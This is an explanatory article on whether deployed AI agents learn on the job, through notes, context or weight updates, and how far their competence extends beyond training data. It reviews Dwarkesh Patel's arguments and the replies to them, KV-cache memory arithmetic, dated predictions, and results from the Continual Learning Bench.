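# On-the-job learning in deployed AI agents, and how far their competence reaches beyond their training data

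## What learning on the job means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools. To fix a fault in a program or reconcile two spreadsheets, for example, it opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Such an agent learns on the job when its experience of earlier tasks in a deployment makes it better at later ones. People do this routinely. By her second month, a bookkeeper no longer has to ask which supplier invoices in the wrong currency. Researchers disagree about how much agents learn this way, and that disagreement is linked to another about how far an agent's competence extends beyond its training data.

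### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a network of simple units, and each connection between them has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Most of this training uses a very large body of text. Developers then adjust the weights further, partly with people's ratings of the model's answers and partly through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts these tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

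All this takes an enormous number of attempts. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt, and it matters here because an agent gets few of either on the job. For example, a company has one accounts database, and its staff may ask forty questions about it in a month.

A model's weights normally stop changing when it is released. Transformer notes that a user's praise for an answer has no effect on the weights. But the context does change from moment to moment. The context is the text a model can read at one time, including the record of its current work. A model shown three product descriptions in a house style will write a fourth to match. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same.

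A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the context, carries out the model's actions and stores whatever lasts between tasks. When the model writes a database query, the harness runs the query, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The same model can therefore make a better or worse agent depending on its harness, so any test of learning on the job tests both together.

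### Where experience can be kept

An agent can keep experience from an earlier task in its context, in stored files or in its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a gradual shift in where experience is kept as large language models have developed, from the weights to external memory and then to the context.

The context is the quickest of these places to write to, but it is limited in size and usually disappears when the session ends. Stored files outlast the session but have no effect until the harness loads them into the context. For this reason, *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) groups notes, skill files and retrieved documents together, as they all change what the model reads without changing the model itself.

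An agent can use knowledge in its weights without loading it into the context window. But adding new knowledge to the weights is difficult, because training can overwrite the weights that held earlier abilities and erase those abilities. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers had seen it in small networks by 1989. It has long been the central problem of continual learning, the research field concerned with acquiring new knowledge in sequence while keeping the old. Developers have partial remedies, such as mixing old material into the new training, or freezing the existing weights and training a small set of extra ones. According to Transformer, the extra weights work for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

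Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional assignments, put all these routes into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, and s for the state the agent keeps outside them, which covers saved notes, saved skills and the current context. The experience, e, consists of records of the agent's actions and their results, with any feedback. The subscript n counts updates. The update operator, U, is any procedure that takes the old weights, the old state and the new experience and produces new weights and a new state. It might be a training run or a line of code that appends a sentence to a file. The update need not help, so a procedure that saves a false note also counts as U.

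For an agent with frozen weights the formula shrinks to this:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The weights stay fixed, and only s changes. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish s from the state of the outside world. For example, a customer record that the agent has edited is part of the world, while a summary of that record in the agent's context is part of s. So when an agent returns to its own half-finished spreadsheet, the saved work is useful, but the agent has not necessarily learned anything and may be no better at spreadsheets than before.

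Most products today follow the shorter formula. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its coding agent, Claude Code, starts with a fresh context. Instruction files written by the user and notes the agent makes from the user's corrections carry knowledge between sessions. Both enter the context as ordinary text, and the agent may not follow them. Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more context and the agent follows them less reliably. OpenAI's *Memories*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, describes a background process that turns earlier sessions into local files and adds them to later ones. The feature is off by default. ChatGPT has had a broadly similar memory feature since April 2024, when OpenAI first let users ask it to remember facts for future chats.

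Gradient Flow's commentary *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that continuing to train a deployed model is a problem of trust as much as of tools. A company would need to know that nobody had poisoned the incoming data and that private details had not leaked into the weights. It would also have to retest the model after each change and be able to undo a bad one.

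At least one company does update its deployed model's weights from users' sessions. Cursor makes a code editor with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from those sessions, turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours. This is an exception to the rule of fixed weights, but Cursor trains on everybody's sessions pooled together, and each user's agent still runs on fixed weights between releases. The process is not aimed at the quirks of one customer's systems, although Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

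### An invented example: forty questions about one database

Suppose a tile wholesaler has an old sales database whose column names mean nothing to an outsider. The column "kz" holds the customer type, where 2 means a trade customer. The column "btr" holds order amounts, in pence for branch orders and in pounds for website orders. Staff ask an agent forty questions, one after another, and the agent may run up to fifteen trial queries on each.

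Question 1 asks how much trade customers owed at the end of March. Consider three agents that share the same model: one that keeps nothing between questions, one that keeps notes, and one whose weights a training run updates each night. All three handle this question the same way. Each lists the tables, looks at some rows, guesses what "kz" means, gets a total that is far too large, works out that the amounts are in pence, and answers correctly after eleven queries.

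Question 40 asks which trade customer's debt has grown most since January.

The agent that keeps nothing is no more capable than it was on the first day. It starts again from the list of tables, needs about eleven queries, and may repeat its mistake with the pence.

The note-keeping agent starts with a file in its context that includes the meaning of "kz" and the units of "btr", so it needs two queries. This works only if the agent wrote those notes earlier, they are correct, and the harness loaded them. If the wholesaler renamed its columns after question 20 and nobody corrected the file, the notes could be worse than having none.

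The weight-updating agent starts with an empty context and no file, but its first query already filters on "kz" and converts the pence. It also needs two queries, provided that thirty-nine questions were enough to shift the weights reliably and that the nightly training did not damage another skill, such as handling dates. One way to run such training is self-distillation, in which the model answers practice questions with the notes in its context and is then trained to give the same answers without them. If the columns change, the model needs more training, because there is no line to delete.

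The note-keeping agent is a simple case of a memory system, a method that condenses experience into notes, rules or skills and supplies them later. A cruder alternative is the full-history agent, which is shown the unedited record of its earlier tasks, here all thirty-nine questions with every query and result. No one has to decide in advance what to write down, but the record grows with each question and may eventually not fit in the context window.

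The example resembles a real test. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents forty questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure names. They allowed fifteen exploratory queries per question and scored each answer by the share of those queries left unused. They also changed the database halfway through. To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each agent both stateful, keeping its experience of earlier tasks, and stateless, without that experience. The gain is an agent's stateful score minus its stateless score on the same tasks.

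By that measure, the note-keeping agent gains nothing on question 1, because it has no notes yet. On question 40 it scores 13/15, or 0.87, and the stateless agent scores 4/15, or 0.27, so the gain is 0.60. Subtracting the stateless agent's score helps avoid mistaking high scores on easy questions for learning. If question 40 were easy and the stateless agent also finished it in three queries, the note-keeping agent's scores would still rise from the first question to the last, but its gain on question 40 would be only 0.07. A strong model can also score well on every question without learning anything.

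The comparison works only if the two runs are otherwise the same. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which applies the same idea to a series of AI research tasks, gives the stateless agent a new session and a clean workspace for every task, with no transcript, code or files from earlier ones. Both runs use the same model, time limit and grading.

### A new problem or an unfamiliar field

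Before question 1, the wholesaler's agents could already write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and they knew in general that a column of amounts might mix units. They had learned both in training. A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and data it was trained on, and databases are surely well inside that range for any current model. The agents still lacked a few specific facts.

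This is a new problem in a familiar field, which is what Asawa and colleagues wanted for their benchmark. The tasks were to be realistic kinds of work, with details that a model couldn't recover from its training and could learn only from experience during the run.

In an unfamiliar field, an agent would lack the skill as well as the particulars. The wholesaler might, for example, also plan its kiln firings in a notation that one engineer devised in the 1980s, with its own rules about what may follow what and no public equivalent. A note that "kz" 2 means trade customers helps an agent that can already write the query, but no single note would let it use the kiln notation. It would have to work out how the whole system behaves by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction in their ranking of learning abilities, where they place adapting to unfamiliar domains, without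 a procedure that people designed for each one, a tier above learning within a given family of tasks.

In practice the boundary is a matter of degree, and outsiders mostly have to guess where it lies because developers rarely publish the full training distribution. Even in a field that training covers well, real work can differ from the training version. Jackson and colleagues report that simulated coding environments closely match the computer side of real ones, and that the hard part to simulate is the person giving the instructions.

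### Four claims that people run together

The debate about agents and experience contains four separate claims:

- The weights of a deployed agent stay fixed.
- Agents gain little from experience.
- Their competence clusters near the training data.
- These limits hold back the economic use of agents.

An agent's gains on the job may be large even if its weights are fixed. Transformer reasons in passing that a model which cannot update its weights cannot really learn from its mistakes, which is true if learning means a change of weights. But if learning means doing question 40 better than a stateless twin would, the note-keeping agent has learned. How often real agents manage this has to be measured. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) holds that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, yet the remedy it proposes centres on better memory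 management. *Learning on the Job* (2026) deliberately keeps the weights frozen and asks whether the feedback from ordinary operation is enough to learn from, given a well-maintained store of notes.

Frequent weight updates also don't guarantee that an agent learns on the job. Composer's weights change several times a day, but a Composer agent working on the wholesaler's database might still get the pence wrong on question 40.

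In principle, clustering near the training data is also independent of gain. An agent might learn the particulars of any database in an afternoon but be unable to work with the kiln notation. Another might handle both at first sight and forget both by the next morning. In real systems the two may well be connected, because agents learn to use notes through training, and that ability could weaken in fields the training didn't cover.

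The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck to the economic use of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also cites, thinks that models would still transform the economy if they stayed at about their current level without it. Both could accept the same facts about weights and gains. A good deal of paid work may need little memory of earlier work, and where it does need some, an employee can write the instruction file by hand. Developers can also widen the training distribution until it covers the jobs that pay. If firms are slow to use agents, the cause might be errors, cost or legal liability, and an agent that learned what "kz" means would still have those problems.

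## Arguments from how the models work

Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice, and that language models don't. He has defended this view in a series of essays since June 2025, and much of the debate consists of replies to them.

### Patel's case

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) drew on his experience running a podcast business. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. He allowed that an average person might start lower, but his human editors got better because they noticed what the audience liked and thought about their own mistakes. The models didn't improve from one session to the next,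 though they did show some improvement within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them its suggestions became good. That improvement was lost when the session ended.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks nobody will learn the saxophone from these instructions, however good they become. Fourteen months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he changed the analogy so that an endless line of students write the notes themselves. He still expected each of them to fail at the first try. This version is closer to current products,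 in which agents keep their own notes.

The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. A lot of what a new employee picks up is easier to write down. The tile wholesaler's "kz" column, for example, can be explained in one line. Another of Patel's examples from June 2025 is also of this kind. Claude Code would undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because it had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change. One more sentence would probably have prevented that. Better notes could fix such failures, but the saxophone analogy is about skills that no notes could teach.

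By mid-2026 he had a fuller argument, which he gave in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Deployment reveals information that a model can't get anywhere else, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there.
2. Any one deployment produces little data.
3. Updating the weights takes a great deal of data.
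4. A model can learn from little data in its context, but the memory this takes grows with everything it reads.

He concludes that agents need a way to move what they learn in context into their weights without losing the ability to learn from a few examples.

On the first step, Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and complains that almost none of this work improves the models. He also doesn't think training beforehand can supply the information models could get from this work. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same faulty program and see which ones fix it, but it can't run the same court case or election campaign a thousand times, and the result of a real one may take months or years to arrive.

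Patel's evidence for the third step is the online learning that companies have shipped. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but all of them train it on the same question of which edits people accept. Patel had seen no model learn different things for different users in this way. This is fair evidence about current methods, but it doesn't show a fixed limit. He describes two possible ways around it, self-distillation and "dreaming", which he calls much more speculative. In dreaming, the model would build a simulation of the workplace it has seen and practise there, so that it could learn more from a little real experience.

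### How much memory six months would take

The fourth step depends partly on arithmetic in a footnote. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design in which each new token can use information from all the earlier ones. When a transformer reads a token, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called keys and values. The system stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the token again. The cache holds whatever the model has worked out from its context so far.

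Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 80 layers, and for every token each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at two bytes a number:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

For comparison, he divides the size of the weights by the amount of training text:

(70 billion weights × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

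320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, so the model uses about 35 million times as much storage for each token in its context as for each token in its training data.

This ratio compares storage space, which is a poor measure of knowledge. Training text is very repetitive, so the weights don't need separate room for each token. The cache uses 320 KB per token, although 17 bits are enough to identify any of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. The model certainly doesn't learn 35 million times as much from a token in its context as from a token in training. The 320 KB figure is more useful for estimating how much memory a context needs.

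Suppose an agent reads and writes a million tokens every working day for six months, or 125 working days. The table shows how large its cache would become if it kept everything, with two other cases for comparison. The first is a person's experience of language, which the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on sample efficiency from June 2026 puts at about 200 million tokens. The second is an agent that watches a screen for eight hours a day. Patel says elsewhere that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so this agent would get through a billion in the same six months.

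| Experience kept in full | Tokens | Cache at 320 KB per token | Cache at 70 KB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 1 million | 0.33 TB | 0.07 TB |
| Six months of work | 125 million | 41 TB | 8.8 TB |
| A person's experience of language | 200 million | 66 TB | 14 TB |
| Six months of watching a screen | 1 billion | 328 TB | 70 TB |

Llama's weights take up only 140 GB, so the cache would outgrow them after about 430,000 tokens, before the end of the first morning. Baseten (2026), a company that runs models for customers, similarly argues that continual learning has to move information from the context into the weights. A larger cache also takes more computation to use, because with ordinary attention the model goes through the whole cache again for every token it writes.

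The last column shows how much a different design can reduce this. For each token, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, stores one compressed list of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes a number, that comes to about 70 KB per token, roughly a fifth of Llama's figure. Patel mentions two other techniques: sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of its cache, and compaction, which shrinks the cache after it has been built. Developers of the leading closed models don't usually publish these details, so it is hard to say how small their caches have become.

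DeepSeek-V3's cache would have to shrink about another ninefold for six months of work to fit into one terabyte of fast memory. That would be a large improvement but not an absurd one, and Patel himself doubts that architecture is the real obstacle. The plain text of those six months would take up only about half a gigabyte, so an agent could keep all of it on an ordinary disk and load the parts it needed. Memory is therefore a serious problem for an agent that keeps its full history in the cache, but a much smaller one for an agent that keeps notes.

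Personal weights would be expensive too. A set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once, and the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the number at over 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek-V3. A full set of weights serving a single user might run at less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency. A large company could send enough requests to avoid this, but the tile wholesaler couldn't. Adding small sets of extra weights to a shared model would avoid much of the cost, if they could hold enough of what the agent had learned.

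### Whether long contexts could be enough

The most direct reply to Patel is that models do learn slowly through their weights, but that this doesn't matter. Patel presents this argument fairly in his own mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Models in training may be a million times less sample-efficient than people, but a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, where it needs few examples and can handle longer and longer tasks. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive. On this view, if those six months of experience fitted into the context, the weights might not need to change.

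The reply is easier to defend if the model keeps notes, because the whole six months then don't have to fit in its context. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that the combination of notes and longer contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. How well notes work also depends partly on the model. The essay describes Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treating notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignored the irrelevant ones.

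Besides cost, Patel objects that skill on short tasks may not carry over well to long ones. He takes a hint of this from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told him that performance may drop when a company serves a model with longer contexts than it trained the model on. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, because a developer can also train on longer contexts if it is willing to pay for them. He also says that people learn by keeping a few insights from each day and forgetting the transcript, and that this compression helps them generalise. But good notes also compress experience, so he still has to show that only changing the weights can do it well enough, which brings the argument back to the saxophone example.

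Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn, raises a deeper objection in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a language model that knows no linear algebra but has textbooks on it in its context. The model produces each token with one pass through the same fixed network. Byrnes argues that if the network can't make sense of the textbooks on the first pass, it can't on the thousandth, and it will make no more sense of its own notes than of the books. A person with the same books would make progress because reading them changes her brain.

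The objection seems right for a model that has none of the relevant concepts. But a real model usually has many of them, and can combine ideas it already understands into new ones as it reads. The objection is therefore weak for a new SQL database and stronger for the kiln notation that one engineer invented. It suggests that agents would learn well from context in fields close to their training and badly in fields far from it.

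### Whether broad training teaches agents to learn

Developers are spending heavily on training environments, which are simulated workplaces where models practise tasks with checkable results. They hope that enough of these environments will also teach models how to get their bearings in an unfamiliar situation, try something else after a failure, and learn quickly from what they find. If so, an agent could learn any new job within its context window. In a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei suggested that continual learning might not be a real barrier, given how well models generalise from their training.

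Two months earlier, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had argued that the spending was a bad sign. Companies were building environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use before they start a job. He wrote that this work is pointless if agents will soon learn such things for themselves, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

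Patel accepts that it is more efficient to teach the use of browsers and other common tools once, in training, than to have every agent learn it again for every customer, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is particular to one company. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and judging whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task in the same laboratory, whereas the biologist can learn such a task from a few examples.

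That is a good argument for the value of learning on the job, but the dilemma about spending is weaker. A company that expects agents to learn for themselves in three years can still make money until then from a model that already knows Excel, and a company that isn't sure when they will has every reason both to train skills in now and to work on continual learning. Patel also seems to have changed his mind about this. In his mid-2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he says training in environments makes an agent competent enough to be sent out to gain experience. On that view, the training is useful even if continual learning arrives soon.

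Patel still regards it as an open question how far such training generalises. As a deliberately extreme test, he asks whether an agent trained this way and dropped into Texas politics in 1948 would give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his Senate seat than Johnson could come up with himself. He adds that even an agent able to learn all that in a session would forget it afterwards unless the learning changed its weights. A good memory system would at least reduce this forgetting.

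### Whether learning is what holds agents back

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply to the June 2025 essay, which Mowshowitz (2025) reprints in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Greenblatt agrees with Patel on much, including the value of learning on the job, and he too doubts that the models of the time could automate most office work. But he thinks most useful tasks run into some other limit first. In software engineering, agents could not match what a person does in three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at working as agents. He suggests that nobody had made much effort to give them continual learning because there were easier improvements to make elsewhere.

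Greenblatt also doubts that the way people learn at work differs in kind from reinforcement learning. A person notices that something went well or badly, or hears it from a colleague, and changes a little. A model could do the same, but at present it would do it worse, because models judge their own work less reliably, especially once they are being trained to satisfy that judgement, and learn less from each example. He sees both weaknesses as matters of degree and thinks both are improving. For the podcast tasks, he thinks some ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that the main obstacle is that no company offers this as an easy feature.

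He does not expect models to match people's sample efficiency soon. By his estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, over three thousand times as many. With that much computing, a model that learned as much per calculation as the best human learners would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore expects developers to rely on other methods for some time, such as far more data, many practice environments, and lessons learned once and shared by every copy of a model.

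Greenblatt's claim about what limits agents was a judgement about mid-2025. Agents can now complete much longer software tasks than they could then, without continual learning, which supports his claim. But as agents become less confused, a larger share of their remaining failures may come from not knowing the particular workplace.

Mowshowitz has more practical objections. If a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to make a model helpful, he suggests starting every session with a set of good examples. If Claude Code forgets why an optimisation matters, the reason can go into a comment in the code, as it would for a human colleague. He also responds to the saxophone example. A model's user can give it hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, send the identical student in again as often as he likes, and let it build tools. With enough work, Mowshowitz says, he could write a program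 that made a robot play the saxophone more or less perfectly. This changes the problem, since the program would be doing the playing and the model would have learned nothing, though that might be enough for an employer who only wants the music.

Mowshowitz also points out how much people invest in human employees. Some take years to pay for themselves, and an American doctor needs four years of medical school and four of residency after college. Few companies have put anything like that effort into a model for one job. Mowshowitz may well be right that it would be worthwhile, but he was mostly guessing when he wrote. He says he doesn't know yet whether the code comments work, only that they should.

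In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert (2025), a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questions the standard that Patel applies. He compares AI developers to aircraft engineers, who stopped trying to copy birds long ago and are now turning the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737. He expects language model systems to learn continually, though not in the way people do. He predicts that better models with more context will pick up what a user wants so well that the lack of weight updates won't matter. He also thinks AI can be valuable without fully replacing a person.

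Lambert and Patel disagree less about the models than they first appear to. Lambert concedes that human work takes an immense amount of context, and Patel concedes that models learn well within a session. They disagree about whether better models and longer contexts will by themselves close the remaining gap between models and human workers, and whether it matters much if they don't.

### Predictions with dates

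In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In the scenario, companies reach continual learning gradually, by training their models further on recent work every week and later every day. Mowshowitz, who quotes Kokotajlo's estimate, was also inclined to bet on an earlier date than Patel's.

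Transformer reports that two people at Anthropic were more optimistic still. In August 2025 Amodei said that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, then predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, was doubtful. He thought that a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was solving, and take in new information without overwriting the old, and that nobody had demonstrated this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another forum essay, argued that recent research had brought learning by updating a model's weights closer than most people assumed.

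Patel made a more modest prediction for 2026. He thought some AI company would probably release a feature it called continual learning, which would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

With less than three months of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks unlikely to come true in any strong sense. Amodei said in February that deployed agents had fixed weights and didn't learn continuously, and in August the Dwarkesh Podcast essay still described continual learning as something to come. New companies were forming to work on it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had started a firm with his former student Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, and he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". According to Sequoia's *Memory and Continual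 Learning*, another new firm, Engram, aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. Sequoia is an investor, and neither page is an independent test of what these firms can do.

Cursor's frequent updates to Composer are perhaps the closest to what Douglas and Patel had in mind for 2026, but they aren't tailored to any one customer. Douglas's wording is open to interpretation, though, and someone who found good notes and long contexts satisfying could say that he was nearly right.

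Patel, too, now seems to expect on-the-job learning sooner than he did. In June 2025 he found it hard to see how models could learn on the job within the next few years. In a mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he sketches how it might work by the end of 2027. An agent would work with someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and if the week went well, the base model would absorb what the agent had learned. He presents this as a possibility and doesn't say how likely it is.

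### What experiments could check

If Patel is right about notes, an agent with frozen weights should improve quickly over its first few tasks, as it writes down the facts that are easy to state, and then level off. A copy of the same model with the same experience trained into its weights should eventually overtake it, provided the training worked. The difference should be largest on tasks that need judgement or a practised skill, and smallest on tasks that need facts, such as the meaning of "kz". An experiment with facts alone couldn't settle whether he is right, because his critics accept that notes can carry facts and the saxophone analogy is consistent with that.

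If the long-context reply is right, a full-history agent will keep improving as its record grows, even beyond the lengths it was trained on. If its gain stops rising, or falls, while there is still room in the context, a larger cache won't help by itself. If Byrnes's argument is right, the gain should also be smaller in unfamiliar fields, however much explanatory material the agent has in context.

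Later models have practised in more environments. If this teaches them to learn on the job, their gain (the difference in score between stateful and stateless runs) should grow from one generation to the next, including on tasks unlike any in training. If scores rise but the gain doesn't, on tasks hard enough to leave room for a larger gain, the models have learned more in advance but have not become better at learning on the job.

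A different experiment, suggested by Greenblatt's claim, would compare an agent's score with and without a perfect set of notes written by someone who knows the workplace well. If the notes hardly help, something other than missing knowledge of the workplace is limiting the agent, and a better way of acquiring that knowledge won't help much either. If they help a great deal, the agent lacked knowledge that notes can supply, and the next step is to test whether it can write such notes itself.

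## Experiments with sequences of related work tasks

*Continual Learning Bench*, published by Asawa and colleagues in June 2026, compares stateful and stateless runs on six tasks from different fields. Agents answer forty questions about a product-review database, monitor radio signals, fix faults in two software libraries, estimate survival rates for an invented disease, play poker and forecast furniture sales. The tasks contain 301 items in all, in sequences ranging from 12 yearly sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker.

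The items in a sequence share a hidden structure that an agent can discover. In the poker task, for example, the agent faces three computer opponents that follow fixed rules. One never folds, one folds unless its cards are strong, and one bets aggressively at first and then turns cautious. An agent that notices these patterns can use them to win money.

Some of this knowledge becomes outdated. The poker opponent changes four times, and two of the opponents return later. After question 20, the database gets a new column of updated prices for electronics, but the old column remains. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can then write a valid query that uses the old column and get a wrong answer.

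Asawa and colleagues accepted a task only if agents started well below the best possible score, the items shared some structure, and working on early items revealed something useful for later ones. Two or three experts in the field then reviewed each task. These rules excluded the easy method of stringing together unrelated questions from existing tests.

### Gain as a share of what is left to gain

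The six tasks have different units. A poker hand is scored in chips and a database question in unused queries, so the gains can't simply be averaged. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide an agent's gain by its headroom, which is the distance between its stateless score and the best possible score:

normalised gain = (average stateful score − average stateless score) ÷ (best possible average score − average stateless score)

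In an invented example, the tile wholesaler's agent averages 0.30 on ten questions without its earlier experience and 0.65 with it. The best possible score is 1, so the agent gained 0.35 of a possible 0.70, a normalised gain of 50%. A stronger agent that rose from 0.80 to 0.90 would also have a normalised gain of 50%, although its score rose by only 0.10.

In practice, an agent can't reach a normalised gain of 100%. In the database task, it would have to answer forty questions correctly without any trial queries, including question 1, when it knows nothing about the database. In the radio task, the scoring program compares every report with the full set of 13 channels, but five channels account for nearly all the activity in the first 30 scans. So a normalised gain of 25% doesn't mean that an agent learned a quarter of what a good human analyst would have learned.

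### What the agents learned

All twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested had a positive average gain, ranging from 6.2% to 25.4%. The highest was from Claude Sonnet 4.6 running as a full-history agent, and the table breaks down this system's result by task. The scores are totals over each sequence, and the last column is calculated from them using the formula.

| Task | Stateless score | Stateful score | Best possible | Normalised gain |
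|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 5.2 | 10.0 | 12 | 71% |
| Database questions | 6.5 | 15.0 | 40 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 19.8 | 36.6 | 90 | 24% |
| Software faults | 7.1 | 9.8 | 19 | 23% |
| Cohort studies | 0.58 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 7% |
| Poker | 317 | 340 | 1,139 | 3% |

Sales forecasting contributes almost half of the 25.4%, and the average over the other five tasks is about 16%. The stateful score in sales forecasting had risen by the third forecast and then stayed up.

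The sales task gives a stateful agent an unusual advantage, though. Each year the agent has to forecast demand at three shops, but it sees the previous year's sales from only one of them. The company throws away its older sales files, but a stateful agent can keep copies in its workspace and fit a statistical model to several years of data. A stateless agent never has more than one shop's sales for one year, so part of the 71% comes from having more data. Still, a sensible analyst in that job would also keep the old files and build a model from them.

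Record-keeping also helps in the radio task, because transmitters fall silent for long periods and an agent that has kept a list of their channels can go on reporting them. In the database task, the stateful agent gained mostly by avoiding complete failures. It usually scored at least something on a question, whereas the stateless agent often scored zero.

The agents learned almost nothing from the cohort studies. An agent receives batches of patient data from five medical studies, one study after another, and after each batch has to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The studies use different column names, measure different traits and recruit unrepresentative patients, so the agent has to combine them to get good estimates. At item 15, one agent found that the current data didn't cover the traits that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had covered them, but the agent decided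 that these groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same figures and scored close to zero. The task also gives no scores along the way, so agents get little help in noticing their mistakes.

In poker, five of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but 115 when it kept its notes.

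These results only partly fit Patel's argument. Agents gained most where they could write down facts, such as a channel's frequency or the meaning of a column, which is consistent with his saxophone analogy. But a poker opponent's habit of never folding is also easy to write down. The agents that lost money by learning had trouble working out what to write or acting on it, which is a different problem from having knowledge that can't be put into words.

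### Memory systems and the noise in the comparison

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. One such system, ACE, maintains a playbook and updates it after every item. With GPT-5.4, ACE had a normalised gain of 8.6%, and a complete run cost $63, the most of any system. The same model with its full history gained 20.1% for $18. A simple notepad had a gain of 7.8%.

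Mem0, which automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, is an exception. With GPT-5.4 it gained 20.2%, also for $18, matching the full history. The evidence therefore counts against two particular ways of condensing experience, which can preserve a wrong or outdated conclusion, but not against memory systems in general.

Many of the smaller differences are also uncertain. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly all the stateful systems five times on each task, but ran each stateless comparison only once. Their error margins for gain are the same as those for the stateful score, so they don't account for chance variation in the stateless run. That variation may be large. In the software task, the stateless totals of the five GPT-5.4 systems ranged from 8.1 to 10.0. Some of this spread may come from the different harnesses, but it is larger than several of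 the gains on that task.

Gain can also be misleading when the stateless run goes badly. In the cohort studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain but the worst stateful score of the twelve systems. Its stateful estimates were less accurate than giving every group the study's average survival rate, and it showed a gain only because its stateless estimates were even worse.

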